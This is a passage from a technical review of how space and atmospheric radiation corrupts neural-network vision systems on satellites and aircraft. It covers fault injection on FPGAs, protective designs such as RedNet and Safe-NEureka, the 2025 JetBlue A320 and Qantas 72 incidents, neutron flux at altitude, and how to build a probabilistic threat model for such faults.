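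Even then, the comparison would need a great many pictures. At the illustrative rate of one error every 2.7 years, a year of flight would most likely pass without errors. At three times that rate, the probability of an error-free year would still be about 33 per cent.

### Chips whose circuits can change

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user defines by loading a configuration file into its memory. This configuration memory determines what each logic block computes and how the blocks connect. If a particle flips a bit in this memory, it changes the circuit. The fault lasts until the system rewrites the bit, and every image processed before then passes through the altered circuit.

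AMD's Versal combines ordinary processors with programmable logic, and AMD sells a space-grade version. In *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, Brown (2026) trained several sizes of YOLO to find aircraft in satellite images and ran them on the commercial version. Most of the work used AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a ready-made accelerator circuit that the user loads into the programmable logic.

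Brown flipped random configuration bits and found that up to 9 per cent of the flips caused a hang or silent data corruption, depending on the DPU's configuration and the size of the network. Brown then tested the DPU in a proton beam to check how well these injections predict its behaviour under radiation. This check is useful because protons also strike the processors and memories, which can cause failures that the injections do not reproduce.

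In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) compared configuration faults with the faults that most software tools inject. They tested 14 image classifiers on a smaller AMD board, without a radiation beam. For each network, they flipped 5,000 configuration bits, one at a time, and classified 500 images after each flip. On a workstation, they separately flipped bits in the networks' weights and forced bits in the intermediate results to 1. The table gives the average share of faults that had each effect.

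| Effect on the 500 pictures | Configuration flips | Weight flips in software | Faults in intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.1% | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| Only confidence scores change | 0.3% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| 1 to 50 classifications change | 5.9% | 24.5% | 12.7% |
| More than 50 change | 6.6% | 25.2% | 6.5% |
| The system hangs or crashes | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

The team concludes that software injection underestimates the effect of faults, but its results support this only for flips that had any effect. Among these, 90 per cent of configuration flips changed at least one classification, compared with 50 per cent of weight flips. Most configuration flips had no effect. Overall, weight flips were more than three times as likely as configuration flips to change a classification or stop the system.

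The comparison also mixes number formats, because the DPU calculates with 8-bit integers and the software tests used the more fragile 32-bit floating-point format. A fairer test would run the same 8-bit network on the DPU and in software.

Configuration faults had similar effects on all 14 networks, while the effects of software faults varied widely. A satellite builder who chooses a network because it tolerates flipped weights may therefore gain little on a DPU. Faults in the connections between logic blocks were especially damaging, and 13.2 per cent of them changed more than 50 classifications.

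How often such faults occur depends on the upset rate per bit, and published rates differ greatly. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, cite about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ upsets per bit per day for low orbit. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* gives 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ for memory chips on the JASON-2 satellite, almost a thousand times as many. JASON-2 orbited at 1,336 kilometres, where the inner radiation belt is more intense, and memory chips vary widely in sensitivity.

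Suppose a DPU uses 50 million configuration bits and 13.6 per cent of flips are harmful, as in the table. The lower rate gives

$$5\times10^{7} \times 5\times10^{-10} \times 0.136 \approx 0.0034\ \text{per day},$$

or one harmful fault about every 300 days. The higher rate gives about three a day. In the first case an occasional restart would do. In the second, the satellite would need scrubbing, which means rewriting the memory from a clean copy at regular intervals.

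Particles can also strike the registers that hold numbers during a calculation. Jonckers and colleagues simulated single-bit faults in these registers for an accelerator that stores its data as 8-bit integers. Faults in the 8-bit registers rarely changed a classification, but a fault in the 32-bit registers, where the accelerator adds up its products, could change a sum by more than a billion. Each sum also stays in its register for many cycles, which gives particles more time to hit it.

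In the worst case, 25 per cent of faults in these registers changed the answer of a simple digit network. The share was about 2.5 per cent for a convolutional network on the same digits, but 30 per cent for a similar network on the harder CIFAR-10 pictures, which it classified with 70.8 per cent accuracy. The team attributes the increase to the CIFAR-10 network's lower certainty, which leaves less room for error. A chip that stores weights as 8-bit integers therefore still holds some large numbers, and the result suggests protecting the 32-bit registers first.

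### Bits that flip together

When a particle crosses a dense memory, the charge it deposits can flip several neighbouring cells, which is called a multiple-cell upset. Chip designers often store the bits of each word far apart so that a small cluster of flips changes only one bit in each affected word, which keeps the errors correctable. Larger clusters can still flip too many bits in one word to correct.

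*A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* presents RedNet, which protects neural networks against clusters of neighbouring bit flips. The paper's emulator takes cluster patterns from a published neutron test of a 28-nanometre chip. The emulator finds where each part of a running network lies in physical memory, then flips neighbouring cells in those patterns. In one example, 200 flipped bits came from 142 single-bit upsets, 16 pairs, four triples and one cluster each of six and eight bits. Clusters made up 13 per cent of the events but contained 29 per cent of the flipped bits.

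The team injected 100 bit errors at a time into a network called ResNet-50, which classifies satellite pictures.

| How the 100 bits were chosen | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single upsets and clusters, in the running program's memory | 47.8–96.1% |
| Single upsets only, in the running program's memory | 31.3–56.2% |
| Random bits, without modelling the hardware | 0.9–1.4% |

Clustered bit flips did more harm than the same number of single flips. But clustering can't explain the largest gap, which is between single upsets in the running program and random bit flips in the model. The running program also contains data other than weights, such as scale factors, and damage to these may be much worse than damage to weights.

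The large losses probably came from unusually bad runs. In later tests with 500 flipped bits, only somewhat more than a tenth of the runs on this task lost at least 10 per cent of their accuracy. When the team confined 100 flips to the most sensitive part of the memory, 93 per cent of the runs lost that much. The location of a fault therefore matters more than the number of bits flipped. Most of the sensitive bits were in the first few layers and some of the middle ones.

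RedNet changes the network in two ways. It replaces the usual activation function, which passes on any positive value however large, with

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } 0 < x \le \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the limit θ comes from the values each layer produces without faults. If θ is 20 and a fault changes a value from 10 to 18, the output rises only from 2.4 to 2.9. If the fault changes it to 10 million, the output is zero.

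RedNet also adds small classifiers after the intermediate layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network gives its answer there and skips the remaining layers. These early exits take advantage of clustering because the flipped bits lie close together, usually within one layer, so a picture that exits before that layer avoids all of them. Early exits can't help when a cluster hits the first layer, because every picture passes through it. In that case, the network depends on the new activation function.

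With RedNet, no run in the 500-flip test lost 10 per cent or more of its accuracy. The team also measured speed and accuracy on a computer identical to the one on the Chaohu-1 satellite. The network processed 8.4 per cent more data per second with a strict exit threshold, and accuracy stayed at 94 per cent. A loose threshold raised the speed gain to 30 per cent but reduced accuracy to 79.4 per cent. An operator must retrain the network before using RedNet.

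Ma and Bloom (2026) found a much smaller benefit in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. They built their own version of RedNet for six tasks in which a network predicts a number, such as a house price. Across a wide range of damage, it removed only about a tenth of the extra error caused by flipped bits. This makes it less certain that the satellite results carry over to other tasks, but it doesn't refute them, because their networks don't process images and their version of RedNet may differ from the original.

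### Running a calculation more than once

The tests of RedNet and of the protections below used emulated faults, except where a beam is mentioned. The oldest protection is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and a voter takes the majority result. Brown applied it to a YOLO circuit that didn't use the DPU. Without protection, 2.55 per cent of random configuration flips affected the circuit, and triplication reduced this share by a factor of four to five. Some harmful flips probably remained because the copies share voters, inputs or connections.

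Triplication needs about three times the chip area. Tedeschi and colleagues designed Safe-NEureka to avoid most of that extra area. They triplicated only the controller, a small part that directs the rest of the accelerator, and added error correction to the connection with the memory. The accelerator's 16 arithmetic units are split into two halves. In the fast mode, each half works on different data. In the safe mode, both halves do the same calculation one clock cycle apart, and a checker compares the results.

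Comparing two copies can reveal an error but not which copy is right, so Safe-NEureka repeats the calculation for the small affected block of data. One repeat adds about 0.5 per cent to the running time of a typical layer with 28 × 28 positions.

The team simulated 100,000 faults in each test, one at a time, in a detailed model of the circuit. Between 6.5 and 7.6 per cent of faults gave a wrong result in the unprotected accelerator. The safe mode cut failures by about 96 per cent, to between 0.20 and 0.25 per cent of faults. These figures count any wrong number in a layer's output, even one that wouldn't change a classification. The simulations didn't include clusters.

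The protected chip is 15 per cent larger. The safe mode roughly halves both speed and energy efficiency, while the fast mode reduces speed by only 5 per cent and efficiency by 11 per cent. A satellite could therefore use the safe mode to avoid a collision and the fast mode to look for clouds.

Most controller faults in the unprotected design caused wrong results instead of hangs, so a watchdog timer would miss them. For instance, a corrupted counter ended a loop early and the accelerator continued with an incomplete sum.

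Tedeschi and colleagues also show that their repair circuit handles far higher fault rates than restarting the whole job in software. Software recovery loses half its performance at 2,000 faults per second, or about 170 million a day, so either method is fast enough for orbit. The stronger argument for the circuit is that its recovery time is predictable.

### A second network that checks the first

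*ESupNNet* adds a small network that reads the main network's final scores and estimates whether a fault has made the answer wrong. This works because the scores a fault-free network gives to the incorrect answers follow a pattern. In the paper's example, when a digit network recognises a 7, it usually also gives fairly high scores to 1, 3 and 9, and its lowest score to 6. When a flipped bit made the network mistake a 5 for a 7, the score for 6 was among the highest, and this mismatch with the pattern for a real 7 exposed the error.

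The team trained the checker on simulated single bit flips in weights and biases. On five image networks, it detected 91 to 95 per cent of the misclassifications caused by flips, but it also raised false alarms for 2.6 to 12 per cent of correct answers. It added 0.3 to 1.1 per cent more parameters and required no change to the main network.

Those rates come from data in which half of the answers were wrong, whereas nearly all answers in orbit would be free of radiation errors. If a fault changes one answer in 10,000, the best checker would catch about 95 of the 100 errors in a million pictures and raise about 25,700 false alarms, so only one alarm in 270 would be real. This is acceptable if the satellite responds by reloading the weights and running the picture again, which adds less than 3 per cent to the number of runs, but not if it deletes the picture.

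The team also tested the checker by flipping many bits at once, and describes these flips as multiple upsets. But the team chose the bits at random, so they didn't form the clusters that a single particle produces.

### Weights that repair themselves

Ma and Bloom store no spare copy of the weights. During training, they push each row of weights towards a pattern that software can describe with at most 32 cosine waves. A flipped bit usually breaks the pattern. Before using a row t, the software calculates the nearest row r that fits the pattern and gives each weight the score

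$$s_i = \frac{(t_i - r_i)^2}{\max_j |t_j|^2}.$$

If a weight in a damaged row has a score above about 0.35, the software mostly replaces it with a value calculated from the others. A weight at this threshold differs from the pattern by about 60 per cent of the largest weight in the row, so the method repairs only large errors. This is sensible for 8-bit weights, since flips in the two highest bits caused 87 per cent of the damage in the team's tests.

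The simulated faults were bursts of neighbouring flips in 8-bit weights, and a third of the strikes flipped more than one bit. Self-repair let the networks take about twice as many flips before their error rose by 5 per cent, and standard error-correcting memory let them take 1.6 times as many. For a 50 per cent rise in error, self-repair still doubled the number of flips they could take, but error correction gave almost no benefit. On undamaged weights, self-repair increased error only slightly for most tasks, by a median of 0.3 per cent, but by 11.8 per cent for one task.

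The doubling matters less given how slowly flips accumulate in orbit. The most fragile unprotected network needed flips in 0.063 per cent of its weight bits before its error rose by 5 per cent. At JASON-2's high upset rate, that many flips would take about 3.6 years to accumulate if the weights were never reloaded. A satellite that reloads them once a week would stay far below that level. With fewer than 1 per cent of the bits flipped, error-correcting memory also did better than self-repair, leaving a median of 49 per cent of the extra error rather than 76 per cent.

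RedNet's results look far more alarming than Ma and Bloom's, since 100 flips in ResNet-50 are only about 0.00005 per cent of its weight bits. The difference is probably because Ma and Bloom assumed that the scale factors, which convert the stored integers into real values, never suffer faults, while RedNet's emulator could flip bits anywhere in the running network's memory. If that is the reason, engineers should protect the scale factors and program data first. These are small enough that even three copies would need little memory.

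### Training with faults

Fault-aware training, which means training a network on simulated faults, adds no computation when the network runs. However, *ESupNNet* notes that it requires retraining the whole network, may reduce accuracy on undamaged data, and prevents a team from using an already validated network as is.

Cavagnero and colleagues cut critical errors tenfold by training networks against faults and capping the values passed between layers. Ma and Bloom's version of that method removed only about 7 per cent of the extra error in their tests. Cavagnero's team corrupted intermediate results, while Ma and Bloom corrupted stored weights, so training against one kind of fault evidently doesn't guarantee protection against another.

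The exact pattern of faults used in training may matter less. Ma and Bloom trained their networks by setting blocks of weights to zero or reversing their signs, then tested them with realistic bursts of bit flips. Training with the realistic bursts instead changed the result by only 3.3 per cent. Both versions included self-repair, which may have hidden part of the difference.

*ESupNNet* cites beam evidence for fault-aware training from a 2022 accelerated radiation test by Gambardella and colleagues, who used networks with low-precision weights. An operator choosing a protection for a particular satellite would still need to compare the network with and without this training by running both versions in a proton beam on the chip that will fly.

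## The 2025 A320 incident and radiation at flight altitude

Aircraft fly below the radiation belts, but cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce neutrons that can flip bits in onboard computers. Airbus suspected such a fault after a JetBlue A320, flight 1230, pitched down without a pilot command on 30 October 2025. The suspect computer runs conventional flight-control software, and the incident involved no vision system or neural network. It is relevant here for what it suggests about particle rates, diagnosis and software design.

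### What happened on flight 1230

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). The French investigation agency BEA reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Even a short drop can injure people, because anyone not wearing a seat belt leaves the seat as soon as the cabin accelerates downwards faster than gravity.

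The crew diverted to Tampa. Technicians later found that one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, ELAC 2, had malfunctioned, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). These computers turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs.

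On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event had found that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order the same day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a matching one, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Airlines had to replace ELAC version L104 with version L103+ before an aircraft's next passenger flight. *Single Event Upset*, an article by the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, reports that about 6,000 aircraft were affected and that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the replacement by 1 December.

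EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 but also allows later approved versions. The worst case it describes is an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

Reverting to an earlier software version does not change how many particles hit the aircraft. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, says that L104 introduced the weakness, as its writer understands it. If so, the update may have left the rate of bit flips (λₖ in the formula from the first section) much the same but raised the chance that a flip would move the elevators (P(critical | k)). An update to a vision system could have the same effect, so a radiation test of one version is weak evidence about the next.

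The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The NTSB's account lists the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Neither that account nor EASA's July directive mentions radiation. Investigators examined the ELACs at Thales, which made them, and sent other components to their manufacturers. They later brought in Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German maker of inertial sensors, as an adviser, which suggests they were looking at more than the ELAC. The NTSB's account describes the investigation as ongoing, so radiation remains Airbus's explanation and not an official finding.

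### Why space-weather scientists doubted the Sun

In *Expert comment*, published the day after Airbus's announcement, Ryden and Dyer (2025) of the University of Surrey called the word "intense" puzzling. They said the aircraft would have encountered only normal radiation for its altitude, because there was no solar event of concern on 30 October. STCE agrees and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause.

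Airbus's statement is compatible with this, because it describes what intense solar radiation *may* do without claiming that the Sun caused this event. Airbus also had a recent reason to worry about the Sun. On 11 November, between the incident and the recall, a solar eruption briefly raised radiation at cruising altitudes to almost ten times its normal level.

The absence of a solar storm is also no evidence against a particle strike. Suppose a storm of that size occurs once every three years and multiplies the upset rate by ten for two hours. It would cause as many upsets as 20 ordinary hours, and three years contain about 26,000 hours, so fewer than one upset in a thousand would happen during a storm.

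The evidence that a particle was involved is indirect. According to STCE, Airbus tested many possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single-event upset. The strength of that conclusion depends on which alternatives Airbus considered, and its statement doesn't list them.

### Qantas flight 72

A similar question stayed open long after an earlier accident. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 pitched down twice within three minutes. According to the official investigation, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously.

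The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the accident to one of three units that measure the aircraft's motion and the air around it. The unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. The flight computers therefore received false spikes, marked as valid, in the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

To guard against false spikes, the computers compared three independent readings. They normally used the average of the first two, but if one of those two differed sharply from the other readings, they used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but failed when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers commanded the aircraft to dive.

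The ATSB never found out what had disturbed the processor. It judged a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely. It found "insufficient evidence" to decide whether a particle strike was the cause. The ATSB's text doesn't support the claim in STCE's article that the investigators considered an upset extremely unlikely. Dyer, who advised the investigation, says in the news article *Struck by a cosmic ray* that a particle strike was the likely cause.

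The unit worked normally after a restart. This is consistent with a flipped bit, but the restart would also have erased the evidence of one. The same failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, too few cases to reveal a pattern on their own.

Two of the three failures happened in the same unit, which is hard to explain by random strikes alone. If each unit had run for 50,000 hours on average, there were about 2,560 units, and the chance that two of three random strikes would hit the same one is about one in 850. The ATSB's explanation, a rare trigger combined with a weakness in a few units, fits better, though the trigger could still have been a particle. Tests of one or two sample chips can miss a weakness that only a few units have.

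### How the air makes neutrons

When a cosmic ray breaks apart a nitrogen or oxygen nucleus high in the atmosphere, it starts a shower of secondary particles that includes neutrons, protons, electrons and muons (short-lived, heavier relatives of the electron). The number of neutrons grows as the shower develops, then falls at lower altitudes as the air absorbs them. Airliners fly below the altitude where the number of neutrons peaks, so they encounter more neutrons the higher they fly.

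Latitude matters because the Earth's magnetic field deflects incoming particles whose momentum is too low for their charge. This threshold, called the cut-off rigidity, is measured in gigavolts (GV) and falls to about zero near the magnetic poles. Particles from the Sun usually have less energy than those from outside the solar system, so latitude matters even more during a solar storm.

*Extreme Atmospheric Radiation Environments & Single Event Effects* (Dyer, 2018) calculated the neutron flux during the storm of 23 February 1956, the largest since measurements began. The table gives the number of neutrons above 10 MeV per square centimetre per hour, averaged over the worst hour.

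| Altitude | 51.5° north (2.5 GV) | 80° north (0 GV) |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 520 | 2,800 |
| 20,000 feet | 44,000 | 390,000 |
| 40,000 feet | 290,000 | 5,800,000 |
| 60,000 feet | 470,000 | 21,000,000 |

At 40,000 feet, an aircraft in the far north would have been exposed to 20 times as many neutrons as one at the latitude of London. Flying lower also reduces exposure, since the neutron flux at 80° north drops by a factor of 15 between 40,000 and 20,000 feet.

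For ordinary days, the avionics standard IEC 62396 uses a nominal flux of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at 40,000 feet and 45° latitude. This figure includes only neutrons above 10 MeV, because the cross-sections of many devices are roughly constant above that energy and fall steeply below it. This is about 460 times the sea-level reference of 13, so a device receives as many of these neutrons in one hour at that altitude as in about 19 days at sea level.

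### Upset rates in memory

For his example, Dyer takes one gigabyte of static memory, the fast type used in caches, with a cross-section of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. Its eight billion bits have a total cross-section of 4 × 10⁻⁴ cm². At the standard's flux, the upset rate is

$$\lambda = 4\times10^{-4}\ \text{cm}^2 \times 6000\ \text{cm}^{-2}\,\text{h}^{-1} = 2.4\ \text{per hour}.$$

In the 1956 storm, the upset rate near the pole would have been about 2,500 per hour, including upsets from protons. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation*, which describes a study published in August 2026, gives a similar range of a few to thousands of upsets per hour.

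Flight measurements support the order of magnitude of the calculation above. *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, cites a 1996 Saab experiment in which a 4-megabit static memory had one upset every 200 flight hours. The calculation would predict one every 800 hours. If the flights met no more than the nominal flux, the chip that flew was at least four times as sensitive as the one in the example. More than one bit flipped in 2 per cent of the upsets.

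Other chips are far less sensitive. The memory that Matana Luza and colleagues tested in a neutron beam would have had about 38 isolated errors per billion hours at sea level, which implies a cross-section of roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm² per bit. At cruising altitude, a gigabyte of it would have one such error in about 480 hours, rather than 2.4 every hour. The choice of memory can therefore affect the error rate more than going from the ground to 40,000 feet does.

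### What neutrons do to a camera at altitude

Dyer and colleagues list flight records for memory chips, autopilots and other electronics, but not for cameras. Mountain laboratories can test electronics in natural radiation. One is ASTEP, at 2,552 metres on the Plateau de Bure in the French Alps, where the neutron flux is about six times that at sea level. It was set up mainly to test memory chips. A test that would take ten years at sea level still takes 20 months there, so engineers usually prefer to use a particle beam, which is faster.

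The proton-damaged X-ray sensors from the first section allow a rough estimate of radiation damage to cameras in flight. In 10,000 flight hours at the standard's flux, a camera receives 6 × 10⁷ neutrons per square centimetre, about a 900th of the number of protons those sensors received. If a neutron displaces as many atoms as one of those protons, which is right only to within a factor of a few, the camera's average dark current would rise by about 12 to 50 per cent, a 900th of the increase in those sensors.

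That average would probably come from a small number of hot pixels, as in Hubble's detectors, so the picture would gain isolated bright dots rather than an even glow. An airline could check this by taking dark frames with the same camera before and after a year of flying, at the same temperature and exposure time, and comparing them with frames from a second camera kept on the ground.

Particles passing through a camera sensor also leave marks in single frames. Protons, electrons and muons are rarer than neutrons but probably cause more streaks, because each one leaves a trail of charge. By Dyer's figures, at least 730,000 of them per hour would have crossed each square centimetre at 40,000 feet near the pole in the 1956 storm. A one-square-centimetre sensor would have taken about 20 hits in a tenth-of-a-second exposure, or about one hit in every five frames at a thousandth of a second. On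 an ordinary day there would be far fewer hits.

### Image models on drones, balloons and aircraft

Flipped weights are as much of a concern on an aircraft as in orbit. A U-Net with 31 million 32-bit weights occupies about a billion bits. Stored without error correction in Dyer's example memory, it would have about seven flips a day at cruising altitude, close to the nine a day estimated earlier for low orbit. The most dangerous flips, those in the highest exponent bit of a weight, would occur about once every 108 hours, which gives a 9 per cent chance of at least one on a ten-hour flight.

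Errors during computation are rarer. The earlier estimate from neutron-beam tests of object detectors was at most one silent error per processor in about 1,500 years at sea level, which becomes one in a little over three years at cruising altitude. A fleet with a thousand such processors in the air would still have up to one error about every 29 hours. Neutrons dominate in the air but not in orbit, so these beam results apply better to aircraft than to satellites.

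Small drones flying within a few hundred feet of the ground are exposed to almost the same neutron flux as a computer on a desk nearby. High-altitude balloons at 60,000 feet can be exposed to more neutrons than an airliner, and they can stay there for weeks without a restart to reload their neural networks' weights.

Total ionising dose, which limits the life of many satellites, hardly matters at flight altitude. In the November 2025 storm, people at 43,000 feet would have received about 80 microsieverts per hour. If that was ten times the normal rate, an aircraft would absorb at most about 0.8 gray (80 rad) in 100,000 flight hours under normal conditions. The Myriad X vision chip failed at more than 800 times that dose.

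Between flights, mechanics can replace a damaged camera, update its bad-pixel map and reload the network's weights. If they reload the weights after every flight, a flipped weight lasts for one flight at most.

A single error on an aircraft can do much more harm than a satellite's lost picture, however, because there are people on board or below. A drone that fails to detect a person while choosing a landing spot may injure them, and discarding a suspicious picture doesn't make the decision safe if the drone has to land within seconds. Qantas 72 illustrates a risk in one simple defence, in which software rejects an implausible result and reuses the last good one for a fixed time. Designers who use this defence need to test what happens when the fault returns just as that time runs out.

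Solar storms also make duplicate computers less effective as protection. If two independent computers each fail with a small probability p in a given period, both fail with probability p². A storm that multiplies the flux by 1,000 multiplies p by 1,000 and p² by a million. The increase affects many aircraft at once, especially those on polar routes.

### What aviation guidance asks for

According to the mailing-list post, aviation regulators have long required protection against single-event upsets. The post names EASA's certification memorandum CM-AS-004, which covers effects on equipment in general, and the industry document DO-248C, which discusses upsets in software. The suggested protections include parity bits, checksums, error-correcting codes and three copies of critical data. The post's writer worked on a system that kept three copies and counted the corruptions.

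These methods suit a network's weights, which don't change in flight, but they can't catch a wrong sum from the processor or a false bright pixel from the camera.

The memorandum also leaves out solar storms. The version that Dyer and colleagues quote covers only the normal radiation of a typical flight, although it states that a solar flare could raise the level by a factor of 300 or more. According to the memorandum, operators are expected to receive some warning and to avoid high latitudes.

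The storm of 11 November 2025 is evidence against relying on radiation warnings. Most of the radiation came within the first two hours, and Dyer and colleagues say the international warning service issued no radiation advisory, although levels near the north coast of Britain reached the service's "severe" category. Existing alerts also produce at least ten false alarms for every real event, according to a statement in AlphaGalileo's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026). The Surrey team proposes a five-level scale tied to dose and upset rates. At 40,000 feet, a gigabyte of memory would have about 13 upsets an hour at the lowest level and about 4,200 at the highest.

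EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks developers to define the conditions in which a model must work and to verify it again after installing it on its target hardware. Developers could account for radiation in both steps by including the expected number of hot pixels in the operating conditions, then injecting bit flips and corrupted calculations while the model runs on the aircraft's own processor. Tests on a workstation would miss faults specific to that processor, such as the block errors that neutrons caused in graphics processors.

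## What a threat model for space and high altitude should assume

The cases differ in where the fault enters the system, what it looks like, how long it lasts and whether anyone checked a neural network's answer.

| Case | Where the fault enters | Shape | Duration | Source of the data | Network output measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JunoCam at Jupiter | Probably the camera's power supply | Grain and parallel lines across the frame | Months, on and off | Flight pictures | No |
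| Hubble's Advanced Camera for Surveys | Single pixels | Scattered bright pixels, a few of them very bright | Until the next annealing, or for good | Dark frames since 2002 | No |
| Comet-camera simulator | Pixels, readout and lens | Scattered pixels, whole lines, blur | One picture, since each gets new faults | Engineers' choices | Not for radiation faults |
| Event camera | Light-sensing part of the pixel | Clusters and lines | About 10 milliseconds | Neutron beam | Yes, for digits with simulated bursts |
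| Cloud detectors | Pictures and stored weights | Hot pixels, dark current, streaks, single flipped bits | One test run | Faults added in software | Yes, as average accuracy |
| Object detectors on GPUs | Processor | Single numbers, lines and blocks | One run | Neutron beam | Yes, as a share of critical errors |
| Myriad X | Vision chip | Wrong boxes, with the cause hidden inside the chip | Some errors recurred | Proton beam | Yes |
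| JetBlue A320 | Flight-control computer, according to Airbus | Corrupted data | A pitch-down of four to five seconds | Incident analysis, still under way | No network on board |

How long a fault lasts depends mostly on where the particle leaves its energy. In the camera on the PICARD solar satellite, one particle can mark a single frame or make a pixel permanently hot (*Dark signal correction for a lukecold frame transfer CCD*, 2013). A flipped bit likewise lasts longer in a stored weight than in an intermediate result. The particle flux alone therefore isn't enough to work out how many faults a picture contains.

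Most faults in these cases are small, but a few are very large. *The CoRoT satellite in flight* (2009) reports that impacts on the space telescope released 5,160 electrons on average, while the largest released more than 1.1 million. Hubble's hot pixels and the numerical errors on GPUs have equally long tails.

The largest gap in the evidence is how radiation damage to a camera affects a network's output. Hubble's records contain fault rates but no network outputs. Lange and colleagues measured outputs but chose the fault severity themselves, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative error rates. None of these sources includes results from a network run on pictures from a camera with known radiation damage.

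### A worst case and a probability distribution

Let δ stand for any fault, in the picture or in the computer, and let H(x, δ) be 1 if the fault changes the system's decision about picture x and 0 otherwise. An adversarial threat model defines a set Δ of allowed changes, and the tester looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} H(x,\delta).$$

One harmful change anywhere in Δ makes this 1, even if it would almost never occur by chance. A radiation threat model has a probability distribution P_e in place of the set, and the tester estimates

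$$p(e) = \Pr_{x,\;\delta \sim P_e}\left[H(x,\delta)=1\right],$$

where e stands for the conditions: orbit or altitude, shielding, temperature, exposure time and the age of the equipment.

A threat model for space and high altitude should estimate how probable harmful faults are. Considering only the worst physically possible fault would be pointless, because physics rules out very little. Enough particles in one exposure could turn the whole picture white, so the worst possible fault always changes the decision for some pictures.

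The orbit matters because the particles are unevenly distributed. Protons in the South Atlantic Anomaly and electrons at high latitudes dominate the exposure in low orbit, and the proton exposure depends on the orbit's altitude and its tilt to the equator, as *Radiation Damage Study of SensL J-Series Silicon Photomultipliers Using 101.4 MeV Protons* (2020) explains. *Background for a gamma-ray satellite on a low-Earth orbit* (2019) finds that flux is lowest in low orbits close to the equator. Hubble stays within 28.5 degrees of the equator, so its records omit the polar regions that many Earth-observing satellites cross. SWAP, a solar telescope in a polar orbit, records bright spikes in the Anomaly and in the auroral ovals around the magnetic poles, according to *The SWAP EUV Imaging Telescope. Part II* (2012).

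Particle flux differs even between positions inside the same satellite. One channel of CoRoT's camera measured 200 protons per square centimetre per second and the other 50, perhaps because different amounts of material shielded them. The eleven-year solar cycle matters less. *Using Cosmic Rays detected by HST as Geophysical Markers I* (2020) analysed more than a billion particle hits on Hubble's detectors and found that the flux outside the Anomaly varied by about 25 per cent over the cycle.

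### Why the average is not enough

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to cover extreme conditions as well as average ones, because the average condition may rarely occur.

Hubble's detectors usually recorded about one hit per square centimetre per second, but the rate reached about 1,100 at the centre of the Anomaly. A satellite that spent one hour a day at half that peak and the other 23 hours in quiet conditions would average about 24. A test at this average would represent a condition the satellite meets only briefly, as it enters and leaves the Anomaly. Conditions also vary within the Anomaly. Zemcov and colleagues (2016), in *An Algorithm for Real-Time Optimal Photocurrent Estimation including Transient Detection*, found that dark pictures taken outside it followed nearly the same smooth curve, while those taken inside it included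 large outliers that were "not rare".

The average is especially misleading for duplicate computers, because the chance that both fail rises with the square of the flux, as it does in a solar storm. If each computer independently has a small chance p of failing in a given minute, the fluxes above make the daily mean of p² larger than the square of the mean by a factor of

$$\frac{\overline{p^2}}{\bar p^{\,2}} = \frac{(1\times 550^2 + 23\times 1^2)/24}{\left[(1\times 550 + 23\times 1)/24\right]^2} \approx 22 .$$

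An engineer who squares the daily average would therefore underestimate double failures by a factor of 22, even though no single particle strikes both computers.

Lasting damage can also concentrate errors in a few cameras. In a fleet of 1,000 cameras, hot pixels might cause a wrong decision in 0.1 per cent of all pictures. Every camera might be wrong once in a thousand pictures, or one camera might be wrong every time and the rest never. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, someone is relying on a camera that never works. Testers should therefore report the error rate of the worst few cameras alongside the fleet's average.

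### The threat model, field by field

The defaults below are starting points for a new design, and measurements of the actual camera and chip should replace them. Rates are per square centimetre of sensor.

| Field | Default | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fault classes in the camera | Particle hits, raised dark level, hot and switching pixels, bright or dead lines, whole-frame noise | Hubble, BRITE, JunoCam |
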